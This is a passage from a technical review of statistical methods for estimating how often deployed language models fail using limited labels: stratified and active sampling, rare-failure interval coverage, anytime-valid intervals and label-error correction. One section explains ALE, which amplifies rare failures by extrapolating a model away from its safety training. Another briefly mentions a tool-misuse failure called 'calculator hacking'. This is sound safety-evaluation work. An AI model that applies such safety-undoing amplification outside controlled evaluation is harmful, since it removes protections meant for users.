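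The conversion assumes that the error is sampling noise and that the pool is much larger than the sample. If an evaluator labels a random 250 items from a pool of 1,000, a method that halves the squared error saves 43% of the labels instead of 50%, because part of the random sample's precision comes from covering so much of the pool. Biased methods have no fixed conversion, since more labels may not remove the bias.

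### Median errors can hide the worst runs

Some papers report the median squared error over repeated runs, which can hide the occasional large errors of weighted samples.

In the earlier case of the proportional rule with low-risk prompts scored at 0.1% instead of 2%, about 90% of samples contain no low-risk failures and give an estimate close to 3.2%. In the rest, each low-risk failure adds about 16 percentage points to the estimate. The root mean squared error is 5.4 points, but the root median squared error is about 1.9.

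Guerriero and colleagues saw this happen with two-stage sampling on one of the digit classifiers. It had by far the highest root mean squared error of any method, but its root median squared error was in line with the others. An evaluator draws only one sample and can't know whether it gives an unusually large error, so the root mean squared error is the safer guide.

The code study describes its figures as medians, but they seem to be means over the models. In clone detection, random sampling should find about 49 failures for the median model and an average of 40 over the three models. The study reports 41, which is closer to the mean.

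### Savings on a different quantity or against a different baseline

*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, reports up to 41% better precision than random sampling, using seven sampling methods. The quantity estimated was the intraclass correlation, which measures how well a judge's scores agree with human ones. As with log loss, the gain may not carry over to the failure rate, because a sample that is good for measuring agreement may be poor for measuring how often a model fails.

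The largest reported savings often come from comparing a method with labelling everything. In *Select, Label, Evaluate*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) tested eight strategies on 18 language datasets and report up to 95% fewer labels, with estimates within 1% of the result on the full test set. But all the strategies, including random sampling, performed about equally well. Their own method, which selects texts on which the heads of a small attention layer disagree, did slightly better when few texts were labelled.

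The 95% figure matches the result on film reviews, where a stopping rule ended labelling after 50 items out of a budget of 1,000. According to the reported cost figures, the same rule stopped random sampling after 100 items, so random sampling also saved 90% of the full budget.

The stopping rule ends labelling when the weighted and unweighted estimates from the same labels differ by less than one percentage point. This shows that the weights hardly matter for that sample, but both estimates could still be far from the true value. For example, if a model is right 95% of the time, an estimate from 50 random labels has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

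### Costs that the number of labels leaves out

Some methods need labels before they can select prompts. If an evaluator with 200 labels uses 50 to train a surrogate model and can't reuse them in the estimate, the other 150 must give 25% less variance per label to match 200 random ones. Purificato and colleagues note that their surrogate strategies have this drawback, because the surrogate must be trained on correct labels.

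Using a pilot can increase the error even when its labels count towards the estimate. In one test, Liu, Zou and colleagues kept the allocation proportional throughout, used the pilot labels only as known results for those prompts, and estimated the rest of the pool from the later labels. The squared error was about 19% higher than with a single proportional sample. Averaging all the labels together removed this increase, but it risks the bias already described if the pilot's results affect the allocation.

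Computing the scores is usually quick by comparison. In the code study, it took a median of about 2.4 minutes per 1,000 items, or 24 minutes for a pool of 10,000. It can take much longer on slow hardware. Qwen took a total of 48.5 hours of processing time to judge the Chatbot Arena pairs on an Apple M2 computer, while Mistral judged the same pairs in about 13 minutes on a graphics processor.

Tuning is harder to account for, because a paper that tries many combinations on fully labelled data can report the best one, while an evaluator with a new pool has to choose before seeing any labels. The results for k-center strata are reassuring here, because those strata beat the study's random baseline with all seven scores on all three tasks.

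### What larger savings had in common

The quality of the judge's scores mattered most. With labels for 5% of each pool, using ten strata lowered the squared error on AlpacaFarm by 17% with Mistral as the judge and by 27% with Qwen. The reductions were 6% and 14% on Chatbot Arena, and 27% and 36% on HelpSteer3. Each comparison used the same responses and human labels, so the difference came from the judge.

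Savings were also larger when the score measured nearly the same thing as the human labels. Stratifying saved the most labels when AutoAIS and the human labellers both assessed whether the evidence supported an answer. Savings were smaller for predicting which of two chatbot responses someone would prefer, which is less clear-cut.

Results also depended on how strongly a method relied on the score. In the code study, the k-center designs gave similar errors with good and mediocre scores, while stratified sampling that allocated labels by the spread of the scores could have more than twice the error of random sampling. The hidden-state scores ranked best for estimation, and the model's confidence ranked best for finding failures. Confidence may have been worse for estimation because using it moved more labels away from items that looked safe but still included failures.

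These savings may not carry over to a model that fails 5% of the time. All but one of the 17 code models failed on about a quarter of the items or more, and the best question-answering system gave unsupported answers 28.6% of the time. At a 5% failure rate, proportional strata would halve the number of labels needed only if the score used to form them predicted failures very well. For example, a score would achieve this if it picked out a twentieth of the pool where the model fails 72% of the time, leaving a 1.5% failure rate in the rest.

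## Rare failures and the reliability of confidence intervals

At a failure rate of 0.2%, the pool of 10,000 prompts contains only 20 failures, and a random sample of 200 contains none of them about two times in three. Most of the other samples contain one failure and give an estimate of 0.5%, which is two and a half times the true rate. No random sample of 200 can give the true rate, because the only possible estimates are 0%, 0.5%, 1% and so on.

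An evaluator needs about 284 random labels to estimate a 5% failure rate to within half its value in either direction. The same relative precision for a 0.2% rate requires about 4,340 labels, which would take around 340 hours at the pace of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*.

Choosing which prompts to label can therefore save more labels when failures are rare. Suppose a risk score flags 100 prompts that contain 16 of the 20 failures, leaving 4 among the other 9,900. Neyman allocation gives 31 of the 200 labels to the flagged prompts and 169 to the rest. The standard error is 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for random sampling. Random sampling would need about 710 labels to match that precision, compared with 319 in the running example. The gain is larger here because the flagged group is smaller. At a 5% failure rate, a group with 80% of the failures must contain at least 400 prompts,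 while at 0.2% it could contain as few as 16.

### An estimate with no visible error

An evaluator with such a good score might prefer to label all 100 flagged prompts, since that finds 16 failures to fix, and use the other 100 labels on a random sample of the rest. The estimate is unbiased, and its standard error is 0.20 points, which is still about what 485 random labels would give.

But about 96% of the time, the sample of 100 unflagged prompts includes none of the 4 remaining failures, and the estimate is 0.16%. The other 4% of samples include at least one. Each labelled prompt from that group represents 99 in the pool, so one failure raises the estimate to 1.15%, and two raise it to 2.14%. The estimates average 0.2%, which is the true rate, but any single estimate is either slightly too low or more than five times too high.

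The usual error bars are even worse than the estimate. When the sample contains no unflagged failures, the standard formula gives a standard error of zero. The flagged group adds no error because every prompt in it is labelled, and the unflagged group adds none because all its labels are passes. The 95% interval is then the single point 0.16%, which misses the true rate. The interval contains the true rate only when the sample includes an unflagged failure, so its coverage is about 4%.

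An exact calculation for the unflagged group avoids this. If 100 random prompts out of 9,900 all pass, up to about 356 of the group could still fail. Adding the 16 known failures gives an interval from 0.16% to 3.7%, whereas a random sample of 200 with no failures gives an interval from 0% to 1.8%. Labelling the flagged prompts proves that the model fails on at least 16 prompts, but it doubles the upper limit. The random sample would be better for showing that the failure rate is below 2%.

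The same problem can affect any method that uses a risk score to choose prompts. As with the mislabelled film reviews, a sample can easily miss the few failures that have low risk scores and therefore large weights. The estimate and its standard error are then both too small, so the interval is narrowest when it is most likely to be wrong. If failures are common, a sample usually contains several of these low-scoring ones and their weights average out, but if failures are rare, most samples contain none.

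### Minimum inclusion probabilities

The standard precaution is to give every prompt a minimum chance of selection. One way is to mix the score-based rule with random sampling:

qᵢ = τ/N + (1 − τ) × (the probability from the score)

When τ is one half, every prompt is at least half as likely to be selected as it would be in a random draw, so no weight is more than twice what it would be under random sampling. With 200 labels, a single failure can then add at most 1 percentage point to the estimate. If the minimum were a tenth instead of a half, a single failure could add up to 5 points.

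At a 5% failure rate, this protection requires few extra labels. In the running example, mixing the square-root rule half and half with random sampling raises the standard error from 1.25 to 1.29 points, which about 14 extra labels would offset. If the low-risk failure rate based on the score is 0.1% but the true rate is 2%, the mixture lowers the standard error from 1.59 to 1.27 points.

When the failure rate is 0.2%, the same minimum is not enough. In the example with 100 flagged prompts, each unflagged prompt already has a 1% chance of selection, half its chance in a random sample. Even if all 200 labels went to the unflagged group, 92% of samples would contain none of its 4 failures. A minimum inclusion probability limits how far one failure can move the estimate, but it can't bring enough of these failures into the sample to show how much they matter.

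The protection also sacrifices more efficiency when the score is very good. If all 20 failures were in the flagged group, labelling its 100 prompts would give the exact failure rate. The other 100 labels would reveal no failures, but the evaluator would still need them to check that the score hadn't missed many.

### Coverage on card fraud

*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on real data. Its method extends the one Wu, Nair and Candès used to predict new models' benchmark results from older models' results. The earlier method could draw the same question twice, while the new one picks only unlabelled items.

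A model predicts the outcome for every unlabelled item before each draw and updates after each label. The method spreads half of the selection probability evenly over the remaining pool and uses the other half to favour items whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. Like LURE, it averages one estimate per draw, but it also corrects for prediction errors, as active statistical inference does.

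One of the eight test datasets contained 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 (0.16%) were fraudulent. The smallest labelling budget was 2.5% of the pool, about 3,560 labels. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate over 1,000 runs.

| Method | How it chooses labels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | At random | 92.1% |
| Prediction-powered inference | At random | 92.1% |
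| Sequential active inference | Goes through the pool in order, favouring uncertain items | 82.0% |
| Pro-active inference | Picks from all unlabelled items, favouring uncertain ones | 64.6% |
| Prediction-powered active testing | Picks from all unlabelled items, favouring large expected errors | 63.4% |

All three methods that used predictions to choose items had poor coverage, even though they spread half of the selection probability evenly across all items. Prediction-powered inference, which used the predictions only in the estimate, had coverage as good as random sampling's. Coverage for random sampling was also below 95%, because a sample of this size contains only about 5.6 fraudulent transactions on average and the intervals rely on a normal approximation.

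Wu and colleagues suspect that confident mistakes made things worse, although they didn't test this separately. The initial model gave 39 of the 223 fraudulent transactions a fraud probability below 1%. If these 39 stayed near the minimum chance of selection, each would have had about a 1.25% chance of being labelled, and around 61% of samples would have contained none of them.

They were right to leave the fraud data out of their efficiency comparisons. They measured efficiency by the estimated variance, so a method that underestimates its own error looks efficient, and the zero-width interval in the earlier example would count as infinitely efficient.

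Coverage was close to 95% on the other seven datasets, which included the accuracy of about 2,200 language models on MMLU-Pro. The new method gave narrower intervals than random sampling on five of the seven. It did worse than prediction-powered inference on three, but did better on all three when the prediction model stayed fixed instead of updating after every label. A method's intervals can therefore have the right coverage but be wider than necessary because its prediction model learns poorly from the labels.

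### What a bootstrap can see

An evaluator normally draws only one sample, so the error bars have to come from that sample. Berrada and colleagues propose a *bootstrap* for LURE. The evaluator draws n losses at random with replacement from the run's n weighted losses, averages them, and repeats this 1,000 times. The variance of the 1,000 averages is an estimate of the variance of the original LURE estimate. Because LURE is unbiased, it also estimates the mean squared error.

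They report that their nominal 95% intervals for the mean squared error of the loss estimate contained the true value 88% of the time. For most runs with at least 100 labels, coverage was about 94%. These figures measure how well the bootstrap estimates the size of the error, not how often an interval around the loss estimate contains the model's true loss.

Even so, this is useful evidence that one run can show roughly how well active testing is working. But the tests used log loss, which is almost never zero, so every labelled item gives information about the variance. With rare failures, nearly every value is zero. Resampling only reuses values already in the sample, so if the sample contains no unflagged failure, none of the 1,000 repetitions will contain one either, and their spread will not reflect the full percentage point that such a failure would have added.

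Berrada and colleagues also point out that the bootstrap treats the draws as independent, although each draw depends on the earlier ones, and that it is not guaranteed to converge to the right answer. For a rare failure rate, it seems best to treat a wide bootstrap interval as a warning and a narrow one as only weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

The simplest way to deal with rare failures is to buy more labels, and cheap labels have made this possible in content moderation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run every day for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. The failures are posts by users, not responses from a model, but the sampling problem is the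 same.

Each item's selection weight is

w = viewsᵛ × (scoreᵍ + ε)

where the score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents v and g control how strongly views and the score affect selection, and both are 1 in production. The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance. Items without a score get a typical one, so new content stays in the pool. The estimate then uses inverse-probability weighting.

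Adding the score to sampling by views increased the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times in three policy areas. These figures show that the score finds violations, but not how much more precise the estimates are. Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates confidential, so a simulation gives a better idea of the precision.

The simulated pool had 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% were violations, and each run labelled 10,000. Using the score with an exponent of 1 raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the range of estimates by 46%, as much as having about 3.4 times as many labels would. An exponent of 2 narrowed the range by roughly another 15%, but reduced the effective sample size to 8% of the number of labels.

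With an exponent of 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the range was 2.9 times as wide as with an exponent of 1. It was also wider than when sampling without the score, because a few very large weights dominated every estimate. The constant ε, set to one millionth, kept every item in the pool but did little to limit the weights. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest exponent that finds enough violations.

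Pinterest also tested what happens when the score gets worse over time. The estimates stayed unbiased, but the range widened by 27% with moderate deterioration and by 63% with severe deterioration. The effective sample size hardly changed, because it depends on the weights and not on how many violations the sample contains. Pinterest therefore monitors both the effective sample size and the width of the range.

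The system also flags days on which a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate, so specialists can check them. This helps with sudden jumps, but it can't identify days when the estimate is low only because the sample missed every heavily weighted violation.

Pinterest reduces that risk by labelling 10,000 to 100,000 items a day and comparing weekly averages. It can afford this because an LLM does the labelling at about 5% of the cost of human review. But when violations are rare, false alarms can outnumber them even if the LLM wrongly flags only a small share of items. Someone with 200 human labels can use the same weighting but doesn't have enough labels to match Pinterest's sample size.

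### Making a rare failure common

Developers with access to a model's internals can instead make the failure more frequent, measure it, and estimate the original rate from the result. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) do this in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* for failures that safety training has made rare. They estimate how often a model fails when it answers the same prompt many times, rather than which prompts in a pool fail.

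The method needs two versions of the model, one from before the safety training and one from after. At each step of a response, both versions give a probability to every possible next token. ALE combines them as

log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) + a constant

Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, and 0 gives the earlier one. Values above 0 push the model further away from its safety training, which should make the failure more common. The method then has three steps:

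1. Generate responses at several values of α without labelling them, and measure how far the output has moved from the earlier model's.
2. Use this to choose a value, α*, at which failures are common but the logarithm of the failure rate still seems to rise in a straight line.
3. Label about 1,000 responses generated at α*, and use the failures to estimate both the failure rate there, P*, and the slope of the line, s.

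One set of labels is enough for the slope because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all the failing responses. The slope of its logarithm is therefore the average, over the failures, of how quickly each response's log-probability changes with α. The two models' token probabilities provide that figure for every response. The estimated rate for the trained model is

P* × e^(−s(α* + 1))

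In one test, the model had to compare two secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison took. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 responses (12%) failed. If the slope were 1.5, the estimate for the trained model would be about 3 failures in 100,000. Because the extrapolation covers a distance of 5.5, a slope 10% too low would make the estimate 2.3 times as high.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 ALE estimates with direct counts, some of which took more than 100,000 responses. Of these estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. This is impressive for rates as low as a few in 100,000, where labelling 1,000 responses directly would usually find no failures. But it is much less precise than people usually expect a failure rate to be. If the true rate is 0.2%, an estimate within a factor of three could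 be anywhere from 0.07% to 0.6%.

The method also works with fewer labels, which matters if people have to provide them. In a wider set of 49 tests on short pieces of code, 39 estimates were within a factor of three with 256 labels, compared with 35 with 64 labels.

The largest underestimate came from a task in which the model had to read a file safely. Safety training had taught the model to use a safe file loader, so amplification mostly brought back the unsafe one. But in the failures that remained after training, the model used the safe loader and didn't handle one type of error. Amplification hardly ever produced that failure, and ALE's estimate was about an eighth of the direct count.

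Reweighting the amplified responses was more accurate than extrapolating from them when amplification produced the right kinds of failure, but could be far worse when it didn't. On one encryption task, the reweighted estimate was about 77 times too low, and even the top of its bootstrap interval was 50 times too low. As with the unflagged failures, the interval can't account for a kind of failure that is missing from the sample.

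ALE can also overestimate if failures are too common at α*, because the line has started to flatten. It therefore gives no estimate when more than half of the labelled responses fail. This happened on one task, where the two estimates would have been 10.8 and 71 times too high. Reichherzer and colleagues added the rule after seeing that task's direct counts, and the 41 comparisons exclude the task. Including its two estimates would make the result 37 out of 43. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-8B, on short coding tasks with automatic checks, so it isn't clear how well ALE would work for medical or legal advice.

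### Why stopping at a narrow interval is unsafe

For one of the direct counts, Reichherzer and colleagues chose to generate 100,000 responses after seeing earlier results. They acknowledge that this makes the count's 95% interval only nominal. Evaluators who label in batches face the same problem, since it seems sensible to stop once the interval is narrow enough.

Suppose the evaluator in the running example labels 100 random prompts, computes the Wald interval, and keeps adding prompts until the margin is 3 percentage points or less. A typical run needs about 200 labels. But about 12% of the time, the first 100 prompts contain at most 2 failures, and the evaluator stops there with an interval that lies entirely below the true rate of 5%.

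With a fixed sample of 200, only about 6% of the intervals would be too low. The stopping rule produces more of these because a sample with too few failures by chance gives a low estimate and so a narrow interval, which ends the labelling. Many of these samples would have recovered if labelling had continued. The errors don't cancel out, because samples with too many failures have wide intervals, so labelling continues and their estimates tend to move back towards the true rate.

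An exact interval would avoid many of these misses, but its guarantee also holds only if the sample size doesn't depend on the results. The same is true of intervals for weighted samples, where missing a heavily weighted failure makes the interval look narrow enough to stop sampling.

### Intervals that allow early stopping

*Anytime-valid* intervals solve this. With 95% probability, all the intervals computed during labelling contain the true rate, so the evaluator can stop at any point.

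An evaluator can build such intervals by imagining a bet against each possible failure rate. To test a rate of 5%, the evaluator starts with $1 and multiplies it by 1.05 after each pass and by 0.05 after each failure. If the rate really is 5%, the bet is fair, because 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 1. The chance that a fair bet ever turns $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. The evaluator can therefore rule out 5% as soon as the total reaches $20, which takes 62 passes in a row. The interval contains all the rates the evaluator hasn't ruled out.

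A fixed sample would need 59 passes to rule out 5% in this way, so the freedom to stop requires only three more labels here. But this bet suits a model that never fails. A single failure loses 95% of the money, so practical methods divide the money among several safer bets, and their intervals are wider.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with judge models. As each item arrives, the method estimates how well the judges' scores predict the human label, and is more likely to request a label when they predict it poorly. Every item has a minimum chance of being labelled. The bets use the weighted labels together with the judges' scores, so bad judges widen the intervals but don't invalidate them.

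One study used an anytime-valid method that combines human labels with judges to estimate how often a DeepSeek model agreed with people's preferences between chatbot responses, which was about 62% of the time. The method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best competing anytime-valid method. However, an ordinary random sample of about 360 labels would give an interval of that width without any judges, provided the evaluator fixed the sample size in advance.

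Their simulations show a similar loss of precision. With a target of 2,000 human labels, the anytime-valid interval was 5.4 points wide, while a fixed-sample interval from the same method was 3.4 points wide. Narrowing the anytime-valid interval to 3.4 points would take roughly two and a half times as many labels.

Gao and colleagues tested the method only on averages between about 50% and 62%. Its guarantee doesn't rely on a normal approximation, so it should also hold for rare failures if the items are drawn independently from a stable source. But the largest possible weight limits the size of the bets. A low minimum chance of selection allows large weights, so the bets would have to be small and would build up evidence slowly, and the intervals could stay too wide to be useful.

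An evaluator with 200 labels can usually use a simpler plan and decide in advance when to check the results. With random sampling and checks at 100 and 200 labels, using a 97.5% exact interval each time keeps the chance that either interval misses the true failure rate to no more than 5%. These intervals are about 14% wider than a single 95% interval, a much smaller increase than is needed to allow stopping at any point.

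## Whether the assumptions hold for a deployed model

To apply an estimate to a deployed model, an evaluator must make assumptions about the prompts, the model and the labels that no confidence interval covers. Researchers have evaluated active testing and stratification on LLMs almost entirely with benchmarks and other fixed collections that already had labels. The evidence from deployment comes mainly from OpenAI, Pinterest and the job site Indeed. It helps evaluators judge the assumptions, but none of it measures how many labels these methods would save on live chatbot traffic.

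### The pool represents the traffic

Every method assumes that the pool of prompts represents those the deployed model receives. Random selection makes an estimate unbiased for the pool, but no sampling rule can select prompts that are missing from it.

Pools built from logs usually leave some users out. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to predict how often new OpenAI models would misbehave after release. They took conversations from an earlier model's deployment, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next response. They excluded users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, enterprise and API traffic, and conversations with attached files. They note that their rates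 best describe the traffic that remained.

The traffic left out of the pool could have any failure rate from 0 to 100%. So if the pool covers a share c of all traffic and has a failure rate of p, the overall failure rate lies between cp and cp + (1 − c). With 90% coverage and a 5% failure rate in the pool, the range is 4.5% to 14.5%, which is wider than the sampling error from 200 random labels.

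Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a pool that doesn't match current traffic. They sampled about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and had five recent OpenAI models write new final responses. They compared the rates of 19 kinds of failure in these responses with the rates in production. For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of about three on average.

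An estimate within a factor of three is good enough to tell common failures from very rare ones, since the rates spanned four orders of magnitude. But if the true rate is 5%, the estimate could be anywhere from 1.7% to 15%. For six kinds of failure linked to agentic work, in which the model uses tools and takes several steps, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. WildChat contains few conversations of that type.

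Traffic also changes while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. They later concluded that using the most recent prompts might have been better than using a long historical window.

An evaluator can check for a mismatch without labels by comparing the pool with recent traffic on language, topic, length, tool use and risk score. If the mix differs, reweighting the strata may be enough. Suppose high-risk prompts make up 10% of the pool but 20% of current traffic. The failure rate on traffic is then 0.2 × 32% + 0.8 × 2% = 8%, and the evaluator can estimate it from the labels already collected. With the 54/146 split, the standard error is 1.57 points.

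*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for this kind of reweighting. The model must fail on each type of prompt at the same rate as before, and the old data must include every type found in the new traffic.

### The model stays the same

A label describes one response from one version of a model. After the model is updated, old labels no longer measure its current failure rate, whichever sampling method was used, so the evaluator needs to collect and label new responses.

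The testing environment can also affect the estimated failure rate. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new responses to prompts from its own deployment, then compared their failure rates with those of its original responses. The model and the source of the prompts were the same, so the remaining differences in failure rates came mainly from the testing environment, such as tools that behaved differently. These environmental differences caused most of the largest errors in the estimates.

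The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model makes a pointless call to its search tool as if it were a calculator. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Old risk scores are less of a problem than old labels. Suppose an update changes the failure rate from 32% to 10% in the high-risk group and from 2% to 6% in the rest, so the overall rate rises from 5% to 6.4%. If an evaluator collects 200 new labels with the old split of 54 high-risk prompts and 146 others, the estimate is still unbiased, because inaccurate risk scores don't bias it. Its standard error is 1.82 percentage points, slightly higher than the 1.73 from random sampling.

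An estimate that reuses the old failure rates would stay at 5% however many new prompts the evaluator scores. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this kind of estimate to compare versions of its service. Pinterest sorts content into ten buckets by a model's score and uses one labelled sample to estimate how much of each bucket belongs to a given category. It then applies the same rates to every experiment, so only the share of views in each bucket changes.

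In one experiment that filtered out high-scoring content, fresh labels showed the category's share of views falling from 3.61% to 2.91%. The bucket method showed a fall from 3.81% to 2.78%, about one and a half times as large. Pinterest altered the published figures for confidentiality, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that bucket rates can be stable enough to show the direction of a change without measuring its size accurately.

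*Active Surrogate Estimators* reports a harsher test on images, in which Kossen and colleagues trained a digit classifier without any 7s, then tested it on digits that included them. When the surrogate was also trained only on the original training data, neither LURE nor the surrogate's own estimate beat random sampling. Retraining the surrogate on newly labelled digits restored its own estimate's advantage over random sampling.

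When Pinterest updates the model that supplies its sampling scores, it estimates the rate with both the old and new scores and checks that the results agree. Dobi and colleagues expect any differences to appear mainly in the width of the intervals. Someone with 200 labels has too few for two samples but can compare each stratum's failure rate with the predicted rate. If the low-risk stratum really fails 2% of the time, as predicted, 8 or more failures among its 146 labels would occur only about 1% of the time, so that result would suggest the score is out of date.

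### One response settles a prompt

Estimating the failure rate over a set of prompts doesn't require this assumption, but deciding whether a particular prompt is safe does. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (September 2026) shows how different these two questions are. It tested two models on 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench, first with five responses per prompt and then with a separate set of 150.

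| Model | Responses per prompt | Share of responses that failed | Prompts with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 7.50% | 771 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 150 | 7.54% | 1,554 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 5 | 0.63% | 84 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 150 | 0.63% | 290 |

Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate, but they missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen could fail. An evaluator who calls a prompt safe after one good response would miss more. These results come from a benchmark, and the paper doesn't test whether its method for finding such prompts works on production traffic.

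A short formula shows how much precision repeated responses cost when the goal is the overall rate. Let B be the variance of the chance of failure between prompts, and W the average variance between responses to the same prompt. With n labels spread over n/m prompts, each answered m times, the variance of the estimate is

(mB + W) / n

For a fixed number of labels, the standard error is smallest when only one response to each prompt is labelled (m = 1). Suppose a tenth of the prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, so the overall failure rate is 5%. The variance in failure rate between prompts (B) is then 0.0225, and the average variance between responses to the same prompt (W) is 0.025. Labelling one response to each of 200 prompts gives a standard error of 1.54 percentage points, while labelling five responses to each of 40 prompts gives 2.62.

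A risk score based only on the prompt can't predict which of several responses to the same prompt will fail, so even a perfect one would explain only B/(B + W), or 47%, of the variance here. A score from a judge model that reads the stored response doesn't have this limit.

The chance of failure on a single prompt matters most when many people send the same prompt or when one failure would do great harm. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate this chance by creating unsafe versions of the model, sampling harmful responses from them, and reweighting the results. Their method can estimate a chance of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, and it matches direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. These tests also used benchmarks, and the method requires enough access to the model to create the unsafe versions.

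One check that needs little extra labelling is to generate a second response to each prompt that failed and label those responses too. If nearly all the prompts fail again, the failures depend mostly on the prompt. If few do, fixing those particular prompts won't remove much of the risk.

### The labels are right

Suppose reviewers catch every real failure but wrongly flag 1% of good answers. If the true failure rate is 1%, they flag

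1% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.99%

so the reported rate is almost double the true one. At a true rate of 5%, they would report 5.95%, and at 0.2% they would report 1.2%. More labels don't help, because the extra labels contain the same errors.

All the sampling methods have this bias, which averages 0.95 points in the running example for both random sampling and the 54/146 split. But a single labelling error can change the estimate more in a stratified sample. Each of the 146 low-risk labels represents about 62 prompts, so one false flag there adds 0.6 percentage points to the estimate, while one in the high-risk group adds less than 0.2. False flags also raise the standard error of the stratified estimate from 1.22 to 1.42 points. A stronger tilt increases the effect of single errors, as with the mislabelled film reviews.

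If the evaluator knows how often reviewers make each kind of mistake, the bias is easy to remove. Let r be the share of failures they catch and f the share of good answers they wrongly flag. The reported rate is then r × p + f × (1 − p), and solving for p gives

p = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the first example, (1.99% − 1%) / 0.99 gives the true rate of 1%.

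In practice, the evaluator has to estimate r and f, which takes more work. Suppose the true false-flag rate is 1%, and a panel of experts estimates it by rechecking 100 answers known to be good. There is a 37% chance that they find no false flags and the correction does nothing. With 200 random labels and a 5% failure rate, the corrected estimate has a root mean squared error of about 1.94 percentage points, compared with 1.92 for the uncorrected one. Rechecking 500 good answers instead of 100 would reduce the corrected estimate's error to 1.74 points.

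In *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, Indeed used the correction to estimate what share of poor job recommendations its system could fix with information it already had. An LLM labelled about 4,000 records, and people checked about 100. The LLM correctly labelled 73.5% of the positives and 77.8% of the negatives. The correction raised the estimate from 56.4% to 66.6%, with a 95% interval from 47.9% to 85.3%.

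That interval is surprisingly wide. If the 100 checked records were a random sample, the human labels alone would have given a margin of about 9 points, half that of the corrected estimate. The correction used those labels only to measure the LLM's error rates, not to estimate the overall rate directly.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had a similar problem when comparing two versions of an interactive evaluation. The correction reduced the measured difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, while a more trusted LLM rater gave 7.0. The corrected interval included zero, so the corrected result couldn't show which version had the higher rate. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian tendencies in LLMs, at least includes this uncertainty in its intervals by resampling the validation data along with the results.

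### Why a labeller's error rates may not carry over

The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same in the validation sample and the pool. It would fail badly on the AIRBench study's data. A human checked 200 of the automatic judge's verdicts and agreed with 80% of them. The published figures imply that the judge caught 73 of 96 failures and wrongly flagged 17 of 104 good answers (16.3%). But it flagged only 7.5% of Qwen's responses on the whole benchmark, so the correction would give a failure rate of about −15%.

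The likely reason is that the 200 responses weren't typical. The judge had flagged 45% of them, so they probably included many more borderline cases than the benchmark as a whole. The study didn't apply the correction, but anyone who used its error rates elsewhere could get a similarly absurd result.

Even with a representative validation sample, the evaluator has to make an assumption about what stays fixed when the traffic changes. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) distinguishes two common assumptions. Under *label shift*, the overall failure rate changes, but the mix of inputs within the failures and within the successes stays the same. Under *covariate shift*, the overall mix of inputs changes, but each kind of input fails as often as before.

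The choice of assumption can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of successes starts to flag 10.7% of responses instead of 6.85%. If its error rates are unchanged, the failure rate has risen from 5% to 10%. If instead flagged and unflagged responses still fail 58.4% and 1.1% of the time, respectively, the failure rate has risen only to 7.2%. The flags alone can't show which assumption is right. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) matches the estimation method to whichever property the evaluator believes is stable.

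A judge's overall error rates can also change when the mix of inputs changes, because it is more accurate on some inputs than others. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of good short answers and 3% of good long ones. If 80% of the good validation answers are short, its overall false-flag rate is 1%. If only half of the good answers in the new traffic are short, the rate rises to 1.75%. If the true failure rate is 1% for both lengths and the judge catches every failure, correcting with the old 1% false-flag rate would give an estimated failure rate of 1.75%.

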